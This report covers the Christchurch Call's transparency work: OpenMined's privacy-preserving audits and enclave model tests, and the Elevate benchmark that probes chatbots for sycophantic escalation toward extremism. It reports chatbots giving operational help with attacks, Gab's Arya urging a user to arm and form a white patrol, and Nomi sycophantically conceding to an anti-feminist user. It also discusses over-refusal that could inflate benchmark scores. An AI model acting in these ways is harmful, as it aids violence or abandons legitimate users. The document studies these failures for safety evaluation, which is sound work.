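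X, formerly Twitter, later published much of its recommendation code, first in 2023 and again in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the code behind X's main timeline and found 13 places where it depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that decide how to filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Researchers can see some of the rules in X's code but not what users were shown, whereas LinkedIn's log lets them see what came first in the feed but not why.

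### The second phase

In February 2025 OpenMined presented the Initiative at the AI Action Summit in Paris, as one of 50 projects chosen by the Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit. The Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) says the participants would like to build a global research network in "future phases", and still describes the project's aim as understanding the role of algorithms in radicalisation.

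This second phase does not seem to have happened. OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit* (2025) mentions the launch of Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI with an initial $400 million, but no money, platform or start date for the Initiative. Nine months later, Wagh and colleagues were still relying on the results from LinkedIn and Dailymotion. They now also used them as evidence for a market in which people and companies would charge for computations on their data without handing it over.

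### From recommender systems to AI models

OpenMined's methods have since found more use in testing AI models. Beers and Toner describe a trial with Anthropic, an AI company, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute wanted to ask a model questions about biology without showing them to Anthropic, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from the institute.

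OpenMined put the model and the questions in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. Running the institute's code on Anthropic's servers, as in the pilot, would have exposed the questions. The enclave would run only code that both sides had approved, and it issued certificates to prove this. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

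The trial used a public model, GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and public biology questions. Beers and Toner acknowledge that the largest models would need significant further engineering, but they consider the basic research problems solved. The trial therefore showed that the procedure works, much as the pilot had for recommender systems.

The documented link between the two projects is OpenMined, the non-profit that built both systems. Dave Buckley co-wrote both the technical report on the audits and OpenMined's account of the enclave trial. Experience from the pilot therefore probably carried over. There is no evidence that Anthropic or the institute took part because of the Christchurch Call, and OpenMined had other projects to learn from, including its work with national statistical offices on trade data.

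### The right to data under EU law

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers no longer depend entirely on a company's goodwill. Article 40(4) gives vetted researchers access to the non-public data they need to assess systemic risks on very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator vets the researchers, so a company cannot refuse a study merely because it dislikes the question. As Bekavac and Mayer explain, systemic risks include the spread of illegal content, and the Act names the design of recommender systems as a factor. A researcher could use Article 40 to seek the evidence on terrorist content that the pilot never produced.

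The pilot's results could not have influenced the Act, which the EU adopted in October 2022, before OpenMined had deployed anything at LinkedIn or Dailymotion. The Act may have influenced the pilot, but this is undocumented. OpenMined suggests that its approach could help platforms comply with the Act, because a regulator can order access to users' data without settling how to protect it, and PySyft offers one way to protect it. But there is no documented case of a platform using PySyft to answer a request under Article 40.

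A legal right does not guarantee quick access. LinkedIn runs a trial programme for researchers under Article 40, but *LinkedIn*, by the Brazilian research group NetLab UFRJ, reports that the assessors applied and got no response. This was only one application, but LinkedIn had already opened 70 million rows of data to the pilot's researchers. NetLab UFRJ also found that LinkedIn offered no equivalent programme in Brazil or the UK, so researchers there may still need a voluntary arrangement like the one the Initiative tested.

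## The Foundation and its test of AI chatbots

The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Christchurch Call in November 2023, the same month the first phase of the audits ended. Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023) reported that government leaders and companies had jointly declared that, without safeguards, terrorists would inevitably turn advanced AI into a weapon.

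The new members took on the pledge's commitments for companies, which suit chatbots rather poorly. For example, sharing hashes is of little use because a chatbot writes each reply anew for one user in private. The closest fit is the commitment to review algorithms that may drive users towards extremist content. Outsiders can test for this much more easily in a chatbot than in a recommender system, because anyone with an account can talk to the chatbot.

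The Call produced such a test, the Elevate benchmark, three years later. By then a charity was running the Call.

### From a government office to a charity

Until 2024, New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet coordinated the Call. In May of that year, Emmanuel Macron and New Zealand's new prime minister, Christopher Luxon, announced that a non-governmental organisation, the Christchurch Call Foundation, would take over. *Government to stop funding ‘The Christchurch Call’* (Lynch, 2024) quotes Macron as saying that France's commitment "remains firm". *Christchurch Call pushed to charity row* (Waatea News, 2024) reports that the Foundation has its head office in Wellington. Jacinda Ardern became its patron. New Zealand stopped funding the Call, and Wolbers expected the Foundation to rely on money from charities and technology companies such as Meta and Microsoft.

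Some critics saw the decision as political, since Ardern's party had lost badly in the 2023 election. Others thought the technology industry had lost interest or the Call had disappointed. Wolbers found some truth in these explanations but still welcomed the change. She compared the Call to ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, and to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards. Both began as small government projects and grew into independent institutions.

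The comparison with ICANN is not very convincing. ICANN collects fees from companies that cannot sell domain names without it, whereas Meta could stop donating to the Foundation and lose only some goodwill. Wolbers's other example is Meta's Oversight Board, which has received over $280 million from the company. Meta has implemented 71% of the Board's recommendations, a respectable share that people can check because the Board publishes what it recommends. The Call's Advisory Network shelved its compliance reports, so there is no similar record for the Call's members.

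The Taxpayers’ Union's *Luxon Must Rule Out Taxpayer Funding For “fatally Compromised” Christchurch Call* attacked the government from the opposite position. The Union, which campaigns for lower public spending in New Zealand, wanted Luxon to promise that the Call would get no public money. It pointed to the dispute over the compliance reports and accused the Call of threatening free expression.

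A charity that depends on company donations could easily be tempted to soften its criticism of companies. The Internet Governance Project complained of a similar problem when it left the Advisory Network, saying that too many civil society groups withheld criticism to keep their privileged access to governments.

In January 2025 Meta put the Foundation in an awkward position by announcing the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. The head of the advocacy group Accountable Tech accused Mark Zuckerberg of "re-opening the floodgates" to hate and conspiracy theories. The Spinoff's *What does Mark Zuckerberg’s big pivot mean for the Christchurch Call?* discussed the implications for the Call. Strictly speaking there may have been none, because the Call covers terrorist and violent extremist content, while fact-checkers deal with false claims. But people usually encounter conspiracy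 theories and grievances long before they see a terrorist manifesto, and little in the Call addresses that earlier stage.

Mackenzie Rice, the Foundation's principal strategic adviser, described its programmes to Jankowicz (2026) in an interview for *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* Besides supporting the original 25 commitments, the Foundation now works on AI safety, platform design and algorithms, and the connections between violent misogyny and terrorism. It also partners with ROOST, a non-profit that develops open-source moderation tools.

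### What other tests measure

Most tests of chatbots and terrorism measure whether the chatbots give practical help. Between November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN posed as users planning school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. The chatbots gave usable assistance in about 75% of their responses and discouraged violence in 12%, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Perplexity assisted in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Anthropic's Claude discouraged violence in 76%. These figures are a year old, and companies have since replaced many of their models.

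A newer test suggests that the problem persists. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, gave more than 130 AI systems hundreds of prompts that imitated people organising terrorist activities. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) and CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October 2026 that three in five systems failed. Tech Against Terrorism also counts more than 30 public cases in which AI gave operational help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. It links these cases to more than 70 deaths, though this does not mean that the attackers would have failed without AI.

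In all these simulations, the user has already decided to do harm. Rice and her colleagues wanted to know how a chatbot responds earlier, while the user's motivation is still forming. They suspected that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, might make matters worse when a user has a grievance.

The Foundation built Elevate with Digital Public Square, a Canadian non-profit. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice describe what they saw as gaps in earlier work. Few studies covered long conversations, in which safeguards can break down and sycophancy becomes more common. Benchmarks such as XGUARD and ExtremeAIGC examined the deliberate production of extremist content but not how people come to accept violence. Windeler and Rice also wanted more extremism specialists to check whether simulated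 users behaved realistically and to help define a safe response.

These are good reasons for a new test, but the attacks that Windeler and Rice cite are less persuasive. Their main example is the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. They write that the attacker allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it, and that OpenAI did not alert the local police although its safety team had recommended doing so. If that account is right, the failures were in giving operational help and in deciding when to call the police, neither of which Elevate measures. Direct support for the concern behind Elevate would require a case in which a chatbot had strengthened somebody's wish to attack.

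### How the Elevate benchmark works

The designers begin with scenarios, which are messages that a user at risk of radicalisation might send. They base these on open-source intelligence, meaning material that anyone can find, such as public posts. A panel then checks whether the scenarios are realistic. It includes researchers and practitioners who work directly with people leaving violent extremism.

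Some scenarios fall under "exploration", in which the user mainly wants information. In these, the chatbot should detect when a request has become risky enough to refuse or to answer only in part. Others fall under "expression", in which the user mainly voices a grievance and the chatbot has to avoid making it more extreme.

In an invented example, a user writes that they lost their job and blames immigrants. A sycophantic chatbot would agree and perhaps give more reasons for resentment. A safer one could take the job loss seriously and continue the conversation without agreeing that immigrants were to blame.

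Each scenario opens a conversation of several turns between an AI-driven simulated user and the chatbot. The later turns matter because a chatbot may answer the opening message sensibly and then give in a little more with each reply. Because the simulated user responds to what the chatbot has just written, two chatbots that receive the same opening message may face quite different conversations by the fifth turn, which makes them harder to compare. A fixed script would send every chatbot the same messages, but the later ones might not make sense as replies.

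Finally, judges score the whole conversation against a rubric. The designers based the rubric on the points of most agreement in their workshops with governments, civil society groups, researchers and platforms. Its baseline, "avoiding ideological escalation", covers both what a chatbot endorses and what it introduces without prompting.

A chatbot fails a conversation when a majority of the judges fail it. This threshold can make a large difference to the result. Suppose three judges read 100 conversations with one chatbot. All three fail 10 of them, exactly two fail another 10, and exactly one fails another 20. The chatbot's failure rate is 20% by majority, but it would be 10% if the judges had to be unanimous and 40% if one objection were enough. Two chatbots could also have the same failure rate even if the judges agreed about one and were split about the other, so the distribution of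 votes would be nearly as informative as the failure rate.

Windeler and Rice planned to compare the verdicts of AI judges with those of human experts, which would serve as the standard. If the two agree closely enough, the benchmark becomes much cheaper to repeat, which is important because companies release new models every few months. However, an AI judge may share the weaknesses of the chatbot it is marking. For example, a model that writes flattering replies may also fail to mark them as harmful.

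The Foundation tested 11 chatbots and presented the benchmark in November 2026. The scores for individual chatbots and the versions tested are hard to find. Readers would need both to judge whether the risk is common or confined to a few products, and whether it persists in current models.

### Simulated users and divided judges

Elevate can show that a chatbot endorsed a hateful idea, but it cannot show that the endorsement would have moved a real person closer to violence, because a simulated user cannot become radicalised. Some people might ignore the endorsement, and others might have found the same encouragement elsewhere. The audits of recommender systems had a similar limit.

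The designers answer this concern with the expert panel, which is better placed than most to judge whether a message sounds like someone drifting towards violence. That is a reasonable answer for the opening messages but a weaker one for the later turns, which the simulation generates as it goes along. If the model playing the user has had safety training, it may be milder or easier to dissuade than a real person. Windeler and Rice describe their dataset of conversations as audited, which should catch the most obvious failures of this kind.

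Real conversations would be better evidence, but the companies hold them. If the companies agreed, PySyft could in principle apply a rubric to stored conversations, though people tell chatbots far more private things than they reveal by scrolling through a feed.

More data would do less to resolve the judges' disagreements. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should not help plan a massacre, but people disagree about how it should respond to someone who is furious about immigration or feminism. The designers encountered this disagreement in the workshops and again when their human evaluators scored the conversations. Rice argues that the disagreement is a reason to have the discussion, because avoiding it would be more dangerous. She told Jankowicz that she did not think the team had got everything right the first time, and that it would refine the boundaries with the Call's community.

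This seems a sensible attitude to a first version, though it means the scores partly reflect who attended the workshops. Platforms were among them, so some companies may have helped write the standard for their own products. Their presence probably made the rubric more practical, but a company is unlikely to argue for a criterion it expects its products to fail.

Jankowicz also raised the objection that many people are only venting to a chatbot, not moving towards violence. They may vastly outnumber the dangerous users. Suppose one in 10,000 people who bring a political grievance to a chatbot is moving towards violence, and the chatbot cuts off 99% of the dangerous users but only 1% of everyone else. Among a million such people, it would cut off 99 who were dangerous and 9,999 who were not. Some of the harmless users might conclude that nobody will listen to them, or move to a less restrictive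 chatbot.

Elevate's division into two kinds of scenario answers part of this objection, though Rice did not make the point herself. In the grievance conversations, the main task is to avoid escalation, and a chatbot can do that while continuing the conversation. The information-seeking conversations are harder, because refusal may be the right response and students, journalists and content moderators ask many of the same things as extremists. All of the scenarios that Windeler and Rice describe imitate vulnerable users. Without a matching set of harmless scenarios, the benchmark cannot measure how often a chatbot refuses people it should have helped, and a company could improve its score by making its chatbot refuse more often.

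Chatbots may have a useful option between answering and refusing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a startup that directs users to crisis support when they seem at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that ThroughLine was in talks with the Christchurch Call about a similar service for violent extremism. ThroughLine would develop a chatbot to intervene, and the Call would provide guidance. The idea is attractive, but people with a political grievance may not see themselves as being in crisis, and some would surely be insulted by an offer of counselling.

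### A similar study of chatbots and companions

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a British research organisation, published the study most similar to Elevate a few months earlier. *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) compared how chatbots respond across different ideologies and phases of radicalisation, and whether their replies escalate or calm a conversation. ISD ran 180 tests, each with ten pairs of prompts and responses. The simulated users moved from curiosity and grievance towards firmer extremist beliefs and possible action.

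Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes two of the conversations. In one, about fears of crime by migrants, Gab.ai's chatbot Arya advised the user to buy guns and form a patrol of white men. In the other, the companion chatbot Nomi gradually conceded points to a user who blamed feminism for harming men, and after ten exchanges it said it would stop defending feminism.

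The Nomi conversation supports testing over several turns, because a test that ended with the first reply would have missed the change. Neither example shows how common such behaviour is. Arya and Nomi are also rather unusual products, so the most widely used assistants may not behave the same way.

The headline figures from these tests are also not directly comparable. Tech Against Terrorism's 60% is a share of AI systems, the 75% found by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN is a share of responses, and Elevate's failures are individual conversations. A chatbot could also do well on one test and badly on another, for example by refusing every request for help with a weapon but agreeing warmly that the user's enemies deserve to suffer.

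### Violence without an ideology

In November 2026 the Foundation and VPI, a partner of the research network VOX-Pol, invited people to the launch of a joint report, *Artificial Intelligence, Violent Extremism and Nihilistic Violence*. "Nihilistic violence" generally refers to attacks by people who have no real political programme but want notoriety or hate society at large. The report's subtitle, as given in a notice shared by Moskovitz (2026), calls for "contextual awareness and threat specific evaluation" in AI safety. A few days earlier, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) had similarly argued in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* that safety work and regulation should better match how such people use AI in practice.

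Elevate's baseline criterion concerns ideological escalation, which makes it hard to apply to nihilistic violence. Someone who admires school shooters and wants to be remembered like them may have no ideology for a chatbot to escalate. The chatbot could avoid extremist slogans and still encourage the user's contempt for other people. One way to test for this would be a separate set of scenarios with criteria that do not depend on ideology.
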